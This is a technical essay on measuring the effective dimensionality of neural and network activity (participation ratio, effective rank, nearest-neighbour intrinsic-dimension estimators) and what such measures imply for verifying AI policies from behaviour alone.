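# Effective dimensionality of policy internals and what it implies for behavioural verification

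## Policies, dimensions and behavioural summaries

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. Animal brains, robot controllers and language models all implement policies. A policy's internals are the activity of its units between observation and action: neural activity in a brain, or hidden activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) in an artificial network. There may be millions of these units. Yet when neuroscientists record many neurons at once, the activity often varies in only a few coordinated ways rather than independently from neuron to neuron (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026, *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*). Effective dimensionality is the general name for any estimate of how many such ways there are.

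If the activity of a policy's thousands of units varies along only a few directions, a few measurements of behaviour may be enough to predict what the policy will do, without examining its internals. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "a few directions" means, and researchers use the phrase for several different things.

### How activity comes to have directions

Take a policy with $N$ units. At any moment their activity is a list of $N$ numbers, which is to say a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the policy goes about its work the point moves, and over a recording it leaves behind a cloud of points. The covariance matrix describes the shape of that cloud. Its entry for units $i$ and $j$ is

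$C_{ij} = \text{average of } (r_i - \bar{r}_i)(r_j - \bar{r}_j)$,

where $r_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $\bar{r}_i$ its mean. The entry is positive when the two units rise and fall together, negative when one rises as the other falls, and near zero when neither pattern holds. On the diagonal, where $i = j$, stands each unit's own variance. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, a review of these methods, take the average over time points and experimental conditions, after first averaging each neuron's response over repeated trials. Variation from one repeat to the next therefore drops out before anyone counts anything.

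The eigenvectors of this matrix are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. For example, if two units each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The first belongs to the direction in which both units rise together, and the second to the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The first direction holds 95% of the total variance, so the cloud is nearly one-dimensional. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation for any number of units, with the axes ranked from most variance to least.

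### Five things called dimension

*Ambient dimension* is the number of units recorded or the width of a network layer. It depends on the recording or the architecture, not on how the activity is organised.

*Linear dimension*, which many authors call embedding dimension, is the number of straight directions needed to capture most of the activity. This number depends on the cut-off chosen for "most". Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe a typical case in which a handful of principal components capture 80% of the variance in the activity of 100 neurons; a 95% cut-off would usually require more components for the same data. The participation ratio, a soft count computed from all the eigenvalues, requires no cut-off.

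*Intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, possibly curved, where the activity lies. Jazayeri and Ostojic use a ring as their example. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but a flat ring needs two linear dimensions and a warped ring needs three or more. When the surface is not curved at all, the linear and intrinsic dimensions are equal. Artificial networks can easily make them differ, as *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) illustrates with three points on a line. A linear layer re-expresses the points in new coordinates, and the common ReLU operation then sets every negative coordinate to zero, which bends the line so that it needs two linear dimensions instead of one.

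Real recordings are noisy and incomplete, and Jazayeri and Ostojic point out that the estimate then depends on the algorithm. Some methods unfold the surface, and others use the distances between neighbouring points.

Grid cells best illustrate the three numbers together. These neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex each fire at a regular hexagonal lattice of places as the animal moves about. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) uses them to argue that one population can be both high-dimensional and low-dimensional without contradiction. The ambient dimension is the number of neurons, over 100, but the activity lies mostly within about six linear dimensions. Within those six, it lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is intrinsically two-dimensional. Perich compares the torus to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The crane takes up three dimensions,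 but the sheet still has two, and you would have to unfold it to read the print.

The example comes from an experiment by Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), reported in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded hundreds of grid cells at a time in freely moving rats and analysed each module separately. A module is a group of cells whose lattices share a spacing and orientation, and the one they used as their main illustration had 149 cells. They kept the first six principal components, partly because later components were much less related to the rat's position. They then counted holes to identify the shape of the population activity. A torus is one connected piece with two independent circular holes and one enclosed cavity, and all six modules showed these features while the rats foraged in an open box. As the rat moved across the floor, the population's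 activity moved continuously across the torus.

Why six, if two coordinates are enough? Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, write down an idealised grid cell that makes this plain. Its firing at position $x$ is a sum of three waves laid across the floor at 0°, 60° and 120°:

$r_i(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{3} \cos(k_a \cdot x - \phi_a^i)$.

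The vectors $k_a$ set the direction and spacing of the waves, and every cell in the module shares them. Only the phases $\phi_a^i$ differ from cell to cell. Expanding each cosine gives

$r_i(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{3} \left[\cos\phi_a^i \cos(k_a \cdot x) + \sin\phi_a^i \sin(k_a \cdot x)\right]$,

so the rat's position enters only through six numbers, a cosine and a sine for each wave. However many cells there are, their joint activity stays within six linear dimensions. Within each cosine–sine pair it runs around a ring. But the three rings do not turn independently: the 60° wave vector is the sum of the other two, so once two of the angles are known the third follows. Two free angles make a torus. Somebody describing this population with straight axes needs six numbers, and somebody who knows its shape needs two.

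Intrinsic and linear dimension are both informative. In Jazayeri and Ostojic's account, intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, and linear dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. If a downstream area reads a population by taking a weighted sum of its activity, it is projecting that activity onto one direction. The more linear directions the activity occupies, the more distinct weighted sums are available, and the easier it is to extract one variable without disturbance from another. But spreading information over arbitrarily many directions can hurt generalisation to new situations. In one recording they review, the activity of a population of head-direction cells in mice forms a ring. Its intrinsic dimension is one (where the animal's head is pointing), but its linear dimension is much larger because the ring twists like an elastic band. They add that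 there is still no direct evidence that the brain uses separate linear readouts of this kind, so their account of linear dimension is more of a working hypothesis than their account of intrinsic dimension.

The remaining two quantities are not measured on the cloud of activity. *Parameter dimension* is the number of free parameters needed to produce a given change in a policy, or to index a family of policies. A set of walking controllers that differ only in their target speed has parameter dimension one, even if each controller contains a million weights. Linear and intrinsic dimension describe how one policy's activity varies from moment to moment, whereas parameter dimension describes how policies differ from one another. Two policies can have activity that lies on the same plane and still behave differently in almost every situation, because each can map observations to points on the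 plane differently.

*Output dimension* is the number of independent quantities in the policy's actions. It can be much smaller than the ambient dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that in primary motor cortex, millions of neurons interact to control the few muscles in a movement. Output dimension can also differ from the intrinsic dimension. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the two-dimensional torus in mice that were head-fixed on a wheel and could run only forward or backward. Gardner and colleagues also found the torus in sleeping rats, which were not moving through space, in five of six modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep.

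### Behavioural summaries, and three things to want from them

A behavioural summary is a small set of statistics computed from a policy's observed actions. One way to produce one is to record the policy's responses to chosen inputs. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) feeds a policy a short list of "probing states" and joins its outputs into a vector, the policy's fingerprint. A second network learns to predict from this fingerprint how well the policy performs, and training adjusts the probing states along with that network's weights. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), which applies the idea to simulated robots, ten probing states were enough to learn a good policy for a one-legged hopper and for a swimmer, but a two-legged walker needed more.

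Test scores are the other familiar kind of behavioural summary. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, with many entries missing, and finds that two underlying factors per model are about right for predicting the scores left out. This is a kind of low dimensionality, but it does not describe activity inside a model. It is closest to parameter dimension, because two numbers largely index this family of policies, to the extent that these benchmarks can be used to distinguish its members.

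Behavioural verification means concluding from behaviour alone that a policy has some required property. This is the usual practice for language models. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls behavioural evaluation the dominant way of assessing alignment (whether a model adheres to its intended objectives) and formalises it. In this formalisation, a policy assigns probabilities to actions, given the history of the interaction and any other information available to the agent. A behavioural test is a finite procedure whose outcome, which may be a full transcript or just an aggregated score, depends only on observable behaviour. A hypothesis about the system is verifiable under a given test if no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of results.

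Singling out one hypothesis about a policy is a demanding standard, and for many purposes it is unnecessary. To verify that a policy never deletes files without permission, an evaluator only needs to show that every hypothesis still compatible with the results shares that property.

How much evidence is enough also depends on the aim, and there are at least three aims that people pursue under the name of verification:

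- **Predicting average performance.** The target is the expected score over some distribution of situations.
- **Bounding the rate of failure.** The target is a statement that the probability of failure, over a stated distribution of situations, lies below some threshold.
- **Excluding any failure.** The target is a statement about every admissible situation, however rare.

The second and third aims come from safety engineering. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, such as a requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. It separates estimating the probability of a violation from proving that none can occur, and uses "verification" only for proof that a system meets its requirements.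 In ordinary talk about AI systems, the word covers all three aims.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 9,999 of 10,000 situations and crashes in the other one. A summary that predicts a 99.99% average success rate is exactly right, and the claim that the controller fails in fewer than one in a thousand situations is also true. The claim that it never crashes is false, and one example of the crash would refute it.

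### The inference in four steps

Let $h$ be the policy's internals at some moment, and let $z$ be the position of $h$ along the $k$ directions in which it varies most, where $k$ is small. The argument from few internal dimensions to trustworthy summaries and a verified policy requires four separate claims.

1. **The measured number is correct.** The policy really uses about $k$ degrees of freedom, and the figure is not a by-product of how somebody recorded or analysed the activity. The claim has content because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a system can look low-dimensional when the recording is short or covers few conditions.

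2. **The directions with most variance are those that control action.** The action depends on $h$ through $z$, or very nearly so, and whatever lies outside the $k$ directions makes no difference that matters. PCA cannot supply this claim, since it ranks directions by variance and makes no reference to action. Bayones and colleagues note that leading components can reflect changes common to all conditions, such as the progress of a trial, while the variables the task is about appear in other components.

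3. **Behaviour reveals the state along them.** Different values of $z$ produce different observable actions, so that an observer who sees only the actions can work back to $z$. This runs in the opposite direction to the second claim. There $z$ had to determine the action; here the action, or a modest number of actions, has to determine $z$.

4. **The situations tested represent those that matter.** Every behavioural summary comes from a probe set, the collection of inputs or situations in which somebody recorded the behaviour. The relation between $z$ and action found there has to hold in use, and so does the way in which observations set $z$ in the first place.

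The meaning of "represent" in the fourth claim depends on the aim. To predict an average, the probe set only needs to resemble the situations in which the policy is used, in their usual proportions. To bound the failure rate, it must also include enough cases for rare failures to have a chance of appearing. To rule out failure altogether, there must be some reason to think that no situation outside the probe set could produce an action unlike those seen inside it.

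## The participation ratio

The first claim in the inference needs a value for $k$, and the participation ratio is a common way to get one without choosing a cut-off.

### From eigenvalues to a count

Let $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Their sum is the total variance, so $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. Now pick a direction at random, with probability equal to its share, and then pick again. The chance of landing on the same direction twice is $\sum_i p_i^2$. If $D$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none, that chance is $D \times (1/D)^2 = 1/D$, and inverting it gives back $D$. The participation ratio is this inverse for any set of eigenvalues:

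$PR = \dfrac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \dfrac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$.

If one direction holds all the variance, the ratio is 1. The two correlated units from the previous section, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, have a ratio of $4/3.62$, or about 1.1. The matrix has rank 2 because its second eigenvalue is nonzero, but the second direction has so little variance that it adds only about 0.1 to the ratio.

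The ratio also follows directly from the entries of the covariance matrix:

$PR = \dfrac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}$.

For the same two units this is $(1+1)^2/(1+1+0.81+0.81)$, the same 1.1. Covariances enter only through their squares in the denominator, so any covariance, positive or negative, lowers the ratio. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, use this to work out what happens as a recording grows. There are $N$ variances but about $N^2$ covariances, so for large $N$ the covariances dominate the denominator. If their mean square stays above zero, the ratio levels off at

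$\dfrac{\left(\text{average variance}\right)^2}{\text{average squared covariance between different units}}$,

and their zebrafish recordings follow this pattern. The limit can be surprisingly low. If every unit has a variance of 1 and the typical correlation between two units is only 0.1, the ratio can't exceed about 100, even with a million units.

### Different shapes, same number

Wang and colleagues give an example of two populations whose clouds have different shapes but the same ratio. One has eigenvalues $\{7, 7, 1\}$ and the other has $\{9, 3, 3\}$. Each set sums to 15 and its squares sum to 99, so both ratios are $225/99 = 25/11$, or about 2.27. But the first cloud is flat, with two wide directions and one narrow one, while the second is elongated, with one wide direction and two narrower ones.

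A single large eigenvalue has a much greater effect. With one eigenvalue of 1000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is $1999^2/1{,}000{,}999$, or about 4, although a thousand directions are in use and about half the variance lies outside the largest. The ratio can't exceed $1/p_{\max}^2$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest direction's share of the variance, so once one direction holds half the variance, the ratio is at most 4, however the rest is distributed. Reading a ratio of 4 as "four directions are enough" is therefore risky. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that if the ratio is $\gamma$, the $\gamma$ largest eigenvalues typically hold 70–80% of the variance, but in this example the top four hold about 50%.

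Effective rank is a similar count based on entropy:

$ER = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$.

Effective rank, like the participation ratio, equals $D$ for $D$ equal directions and 1 for a single direction. It gives more weight to the long tail of small eigenvalues, because squaring a small share $p$ makes it negligible, whereas $-p \ln p$ shrinks much more slowly. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank.

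| Eigenvalues | Share of the largest | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 0.1 | 95% | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 7, 7, 1 | 47% | 2.27 | 2.44 |
| 9, 3, 3 | 60% | 2.27 | 2.59 |
| 1000, and 999 of 1 | 50% | 3.99 | 63 |

Whether the participation ratio or effective rank is better depends on what is in the tail of the spectrum. The tail may contain rare, low-variance signals that affect behaviour, or it may contain noise. Neither formula can distinguish the two, and noise affects effective rank more.

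Effective rank is ambiguous too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, apply the same exponential of entropy to the metaphors for time that language models produce. They point out that an effective number near two can come from two equally common metaphors or from one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Among responses that committed to a single metaphor, the number was 1.86, and this was clearly the second case, since 85% of the responses compared time to a river.

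Neither count measures how large the variation is, since multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves both unchanged. In their paper, time had one of the smallest spreads of responses among the twelve topics tested, yet it ranked near the top on effective rank and participation ratio because the little variation it had pointed in many directions. Similarly, a policy whose activity barely moves can have a high participation ratio if the movement is random jitter.

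Papers use these names inconsistently, so values reported under the same name may not be comparable. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, calls the participation ratio formula "effective rank" and applies it to a matrix of sensitivities of outputs to inputs rather than to a covariance matrix. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a participation ratio computed from the energy of each unit instead of from eigenvalues. That version measures how evenly the units share the activity and ignores correlations, so for the two correlated units above it would give 2, whereas the covariance version gives 1.1.

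### Outlier activations, centring and scaling

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often produce something like an eigenvalue of 1000 beside many of 1. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) uses the term "massive activation" for a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They occur mostly at a single token position (a token is a word or piece of a word) and hardly change from one input to the next.

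Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1, and one of them jumps to 1,000 on one token in every hundred. That unit's variance is then about 9,900, which is more than all the others combined, and the participation ratio drops from 4,096 to 2. Leaving out the tokens where the unit jumps restores the ratio to 4,096, but subtracting each unit's mean does not, because the unit's value still differs between tokens. If an experimenter records only the token position where the jump occurs, across many inputs, the large value is nearly constant, so subtracting the mean removes most of it.

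Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a version of this for the uncentred activations of a single sequence. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. In the middle layers of the models they studied, the first token's vector grows by a factor of a thousand or more, so this share is close to 1. To test the cause directly, they removed one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

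The usual remedy is to rescale each unit's activity by dividing it by its standard deviation, which gives every unit a variance of 1 and turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports the participation ratio before and after rescaling for three open-weight language models. It went from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.5 to 89 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43 to 94 for OLMo-3-7B, which has no comparable outlier. Before rescaling, Qwen looks one-dimensional and OLMo looks moderate in dimension. Afterwards, they differ by a factor of about 2.4.

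A single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen, so the $1/p_{\max}^2$ bound would allow a ratio as high as 2.9. For the ratio to be as low as 1.0, the leading direction must hold more than 95% of the variance. Presumably several outlier coordinates vary together and form that direction.

For Qwen's activity, the raw ratio of 1.0 measures how the variance is distributed and the rescaled ratio of 39 measures how the units are correlated, so 39 isn't the real dimension and 1.0 isn't a mistake. Rescaling reduces the influence of outliers, but it can also amplify noise, because it gives a nearly silent unit the same weight as a very active one. A raw value near 1 isn't evidence that one number controls the policy, and it may be a by-product of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes work by Park and colleagues, who trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters with a different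 optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and got none of the usual outliers.

The participation ratio also depends on how the activity is centred. Chun and colleagues distinguish *task dimensionality*, for which one subtracts each unit's mean across inputs, from *neuron dimensionality*, for which one subtracts each input's mean across units. The two generally differ. Task dimensionality is the natural choice here because the question is how activity varies with the situation. Without any centring, a constant offset shared by all inputs counts as a direction, and a large offset alone can pull the ratio towards 1.

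The ratio also depends on the token and layer measured. For the same texts and layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found a raw ratio of about 10 at the control token just before the model's reply and 97 at the last token of the request. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), the ratio in 12-layer models with 768 units per layer drops to about 10 in the middle and rises to 70 or more at the last layer. Oskin also trained models under pressure to keep every layer close to the output direction. This cut the ratio in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, but scores on three standard measures of language ability stayed within the normal range, so a behavioural summary based on those scores would not have shown the change.

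### Small samples make activity look simpler

So far the eigenvalues have been exact. In practice an experimenter has $P$ inputs and $Q$ units, and wants the ratio that a practically unlimited supply of both would give. Call this true value $\gamma$. The obvious approach is to put the sample's eigenvalues into the formula, and Chun and colleagues show that this naive estimate is biased in a simple way:

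$\dfrac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{Q} + \dfrac{1}{\gamma}$,

where the left side is an average over samples. The rule assumes that $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$ are all large, that the data are centred, that every input evokes about the same total response, and that every unit is about equally responsive overall.

To see where the extra terms come from, let $\Phi_{i\alpha}$ be the activity of unit $\alpha$ for input $i$, and let $k_{ij}$ be the average of $\Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}$ over units, a measure of how similar the responses to inputs $i$ and $j$ are. Setting the algebra of centring aside, the participation ratio is also

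$\dfrac{\left(\text{average of } k_{ii}\right)^2}{\text{average of } k_{ij}^2 \text{ over all pairs}}$.

So the ratio is high when different inputs produce dissimilar activity. But in a sample of $P$ inputs, one in every $P$ pairs matches an input with itself, and these two are always perfectly similar. Such pairs inflate the denominator and add $1/P$ to the inverse of the ratio. The $1/Q$ arises in the same way, because squaring $k_{ij}$ multiplies each unit's contribution by every unit's contribution, including its own.

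With a true value of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, the sum is $0.02 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.035$, so the naive estimate is about 29. A true value of 500 would give about 59, and no true value could give much more than 67. A naive estimate of 60 from such a recording is therefore almost no evidence that the activity is low-dimensional.

The bias gets worse when responses are uneven. The more general form of the rule replaces $P$ with the effective number of inputs that evoke a large response. If only a tenth of the 200 inputs do so, $P$ is effectively 20, and the estimate falls from 29 to about 12. Massive activations therefore distort the estimate in a second way, since a few tokens with enormous responses reduce the effective sample size.

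All of this favours the first claim of the inference, so someone who hopes to find few dimensions will get a lower estimate by collecting less data.

### Correcting the estimate

Chun and colleagues therefore propose a correction that leaves out the coinciding terms, averaging only over products in which the inputs are all different and the two units are different. Centring brings in products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. Summing over distinct indices directly would be slow, but ordinary sums give the same result, as in $\sum_{i \neq j} u_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} u_{ij} - \sum_i u_{ii}$, and the amount of computation grows no faster than with the naive method. The method does not require knowing how the inputs or units are distributed.

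This gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. The correction removes error that grows roughly with $\gamma^2$. The remaining error grows with $\gamma$ and vanishes in some symmetrical cases.

Noise usually causes the opposite error. If each unit has independent noise with as much variance as its signal, a large recording will give a ratio about four times too high, because the noise doubles the total variance without making different inputs any more similar. To correct for this, Chun and colleagues record the same inputs and units twice and take one factor of each product from each trial. When a signal $s$ comes with noise $n_1$ on the first trial and $n_2$ on the second, the average of $(s+n_1)(s+n_2)$ is $s^2$ if the noise averages zero and is independent between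 trials. Squaring a single trial would leave the noise variance in the result. The method doesn't remove slow drift or shared changes in gain, because they persist from one trial to the next. A language model's activations on a fixed text are essentially repeatable, so sampling is the main concern there.

The evidence for the corrected estimator is good, though some of it is stronger than the rest. Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data with a true value of 50, first varying the number of inputs with units fixed at 100, then varying the number of units with inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 except in very small samples. Because the true value is known, this is a good test of accuracy. It is a weaker test of how the estimator handles noise, because in the model as they write it, the signal has a variance of 50 and the noise only 0.2.

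They then used four sets of recordings made while animals or people looked at natural images: calcium imaging from mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and fMRI from human visual cortex. Nobody knows the true dimension of these data, so they checked how much each estimate changed when they discarded part of the data. The estimate corrected for both inputs and neurons changed least. Correcting for only one left an estimate that still depended on the number of the other. This stability is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient, since an estimate inflated by slow drift could be just as stable.

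The Llama 3 test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded activations at the last token of each sentence, in layers of 4,096 units. All the units are available, so only the shortage of inputs should matter, and correcting for inputs alone did as well as correcting for both inputs and units. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive method's estimate of the dimension was much too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

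*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse profile, with the participation ratio falling to its lower bound in the middle layers of all eight models tested and rising again at the end. Chakraborty and colleagues pool all the tokens of their prompts, including the first token with its massive activation, whereas Chun and colleagues use only the last token of each sentence. That difference is probably enough to explain the opposite profiles, although nobody seems to have checked by running both procedures on one model.

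### What a reported value has to state

"Llama has a participation ratio of 10" means little without the probe set (including the layer and token positions), the centring, any rescaling of units, the numbers of inputs and units, and whether the estimate was corrected for sampling or noise. Reblitz-Richardson gives most of these details for the value of 10, which comes from a covariance matrix of unrescaled activations at one layer, on the control token before the reply, across 240 texts. A reader can use them to estimate the sampling bias. If the simple rule held, the 10 would rise only to about 11 with unlimited texts, but the 97 at the last token of the request would rise to about 164.

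Reblitz-Richardson also gives a reference value, obtained by shuffling each unit's activity independently across the texts. Shuffling preserves every unit's variance but destroys the correlations between units, so the reference is the participation ratio that the same number of texts would give if the units were unrelated. In all four models measured at the control token, the participation ratio was 4–8% of this reference, which is better evidence of low dimension than the participation ratio alone.

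Chakraborty and colleagues, like some other authors, divide the ratio by its largest possible value, so readers need that value to recover the count. They advise comparing absolute values only under a fixed protocol.

The probe set is the only one of these details that no formula can make up for. The corrected estimator extrapolates only to more inputs of the same kind. Chun and colleagues offer a way to reweight inputs recorded in the wrong proportions, but it works only if the recording includes every kind of input in the intended set, so the dimension remains unknown for kinds of situation that nobody recorded.

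## Intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours

The participation ratio counts straight directions, so it can be the same for a curved sheet of activity as for a solid cloud. Researchers usually estimate how many coordinates are needed to locate a point on the sheet by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours within a given distance of a point increases with that distance.

### Counting neighbours

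Scatter points evenly along a line, choose one, and count the others within a distance $r$. Doubling $r$ doubles the count. On a flat sheet it quadruples the count, because area grows as $r^2$, and in a solid block it multiplies the count by eight. In general the number of neighbours is about

$N(r) \approx \rho\,\omega_d\,r^d$,

where $\rho$ is the density of points and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The exponent $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Curvature makes little difference when $r$ is small, since a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. On the grid-cell torus, doubling a small radius quadruples the count, even though the torus extends through six linear dimensions.

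Fitting this growth directly takes a number of points that rises exponentially with $d$, and uneven density distorts the fit. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents TwoNN, a method that uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The method depends on the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.

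Suppose the density is constant out to $r_2$. Then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some value $m$ exactly when the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$, and this smaller ball has a fraction $1/m^d$ of the volume. So

$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$.

The density cancels out, so it may vary between regions as long as it is roughly constant between each point and its second neighbour. Half of all ratios exceed 2 in one dimension, but only about one in a thousand does in ten dimensions, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

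Taking logarithms gives $-\ln P(\mu > m) = d \ln m$, a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. To estimate the slope, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, use the share of ratios at or below each one in place of the theoretical probability, and fit the line. Here are five invented ratios:

| Ratio $\mu$ | $\ln \mu$ | Share at or below | $-\ln(1 - \text{share})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
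| 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 2.0 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 2.4 | 0.875 | 1.0 | infinite |

The last row can't be used in the fit. For the other four, the slope is the sum of the products of the second and fourth columns divided by the sum of the squares of the second column, which is $1.642/0.723$, or about 2.3. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio. Half the ratios should exceed the median, so $d = \ln 2/\ln \mu_{\text{median}}$, which is $0.693/0.405$, or about 1.7.

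Facco and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios because a few isolated points can change the line's slope. Discarding these ratios left the estimate at 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, but raised it from 6 to 22 for a 20-dimensional dataset with many far-flung points.

### More neighbours, wider scales

The same probability law leads to a maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. The logarithm of $\mu$ has an average of $1/d$, so $d$ is roughly the number of points $n$ divided by the sum of the logarithms. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give the unbiased version:

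$\hat{d} = \dfrac{n-1}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$.

For the five invented ratios this is $4/2.33$, or about 1.7. Their formula for the 95% confidence interval gives 0.7 to 4.4, so five points are barely enough to tell a line from a four-dimensional cloud. With 5,000 points the interval would extend about 3% either side of the estimate.

An older estimator uses more neighbours of each point. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, take the distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest and compute

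$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\dfrac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \dfrac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$,

then average over all points $x$. More neighbours make the estimate at each point steadier, with a variance of about $d^2/(k-3)$, but the density must then be constant over a larger region.

One of Levina and Bickel's tests shows how their estimate differs from the participation ratio. They drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud and gradually raised the correlation between every pair of coordinates, which stretches the cloud into a cigar shape. The participation ratio falls from 5 to about 1.2 by the time the correlation reaches 0.9. Their estimate didn't drop until the correlation was very close to 1, because the stretched cloud still has five dimensions at small scales. Near that point the estimate depended heavily on sample size, since 100 points looked like a line but 2,000 were dense enough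 to show the other dimensions.

Denti and colleagues' own estimator, Gride, lets the experimenter choose how closely to look. It replaces the first and second neighbours with the $n_1$-th and $n_2$-th, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$. Going from $n_1$ neighbours to $2n_1$ doubles the count, so the radius must grow by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$. The exact probability density of the ratio is

$f(\mu) = \dfrac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_1 - 1}}{B(n_1, n_1)\,\mu^{(2n_1 - 1)d + 1}}$,

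where $B$ is the Beta function, a normalising constant here. A computer then searches for the $d$ that maximises the likelihood. With $n_1 = 1$ the formula reduces to TwoNN, and larger values of $n_1$ measure the cloud at a coarser scale.

### Two opposite errors

Noise makes the estimates too high. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, a one-dimensional curve, in three-dimensional space and added random noise to every coordinate. TwoNN gave 2.99 because each point differed from its two nearest neighbours mainly by noise, which fills all three dimensions. Gride gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 with the 750th and 1,500th.

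The last value is correct, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, because in another test, with uniform cubes of up to ten dimensions, the estimate fell towards 1 whenever the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole dataset. A plateau, meaning a range of scales over which the estimate holds steady, is more convincing. There is no plateau for the noisy spiral at these four scales, though Gride's estimate did level off near 1 for a second spiral with less noise.

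More data can make the problem worse. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat two-dimensional sheet. With about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave 2, but as they used more of their 50,000 points, the nearest neighbours came closer together, noise dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. The participation ratio also tends to rise with sample size, but it gets closer to the true value as it does. TwoNN's higher estimate describes the noisy data more accurately, since the noise directions are part of the data, but it is further from the dimension of the underlying sheet, which is the quantity of interest.

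Real data may have no plateau. In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) saw none in two collections of handwritten digits. They propose choosing the scale separately for each point, by enlarging its neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test requires a value for $d$, so they start with TwoNN's estimate, then alternate between choosing neighbourhoods and re-estimating $d$ until the estimate settles. This lowered the estimate from 15.2 to 13.5 for one collection and from 10.4 to 8.1 for the other. On a noisy band whose true dimension is 2, the method gave 2.35.

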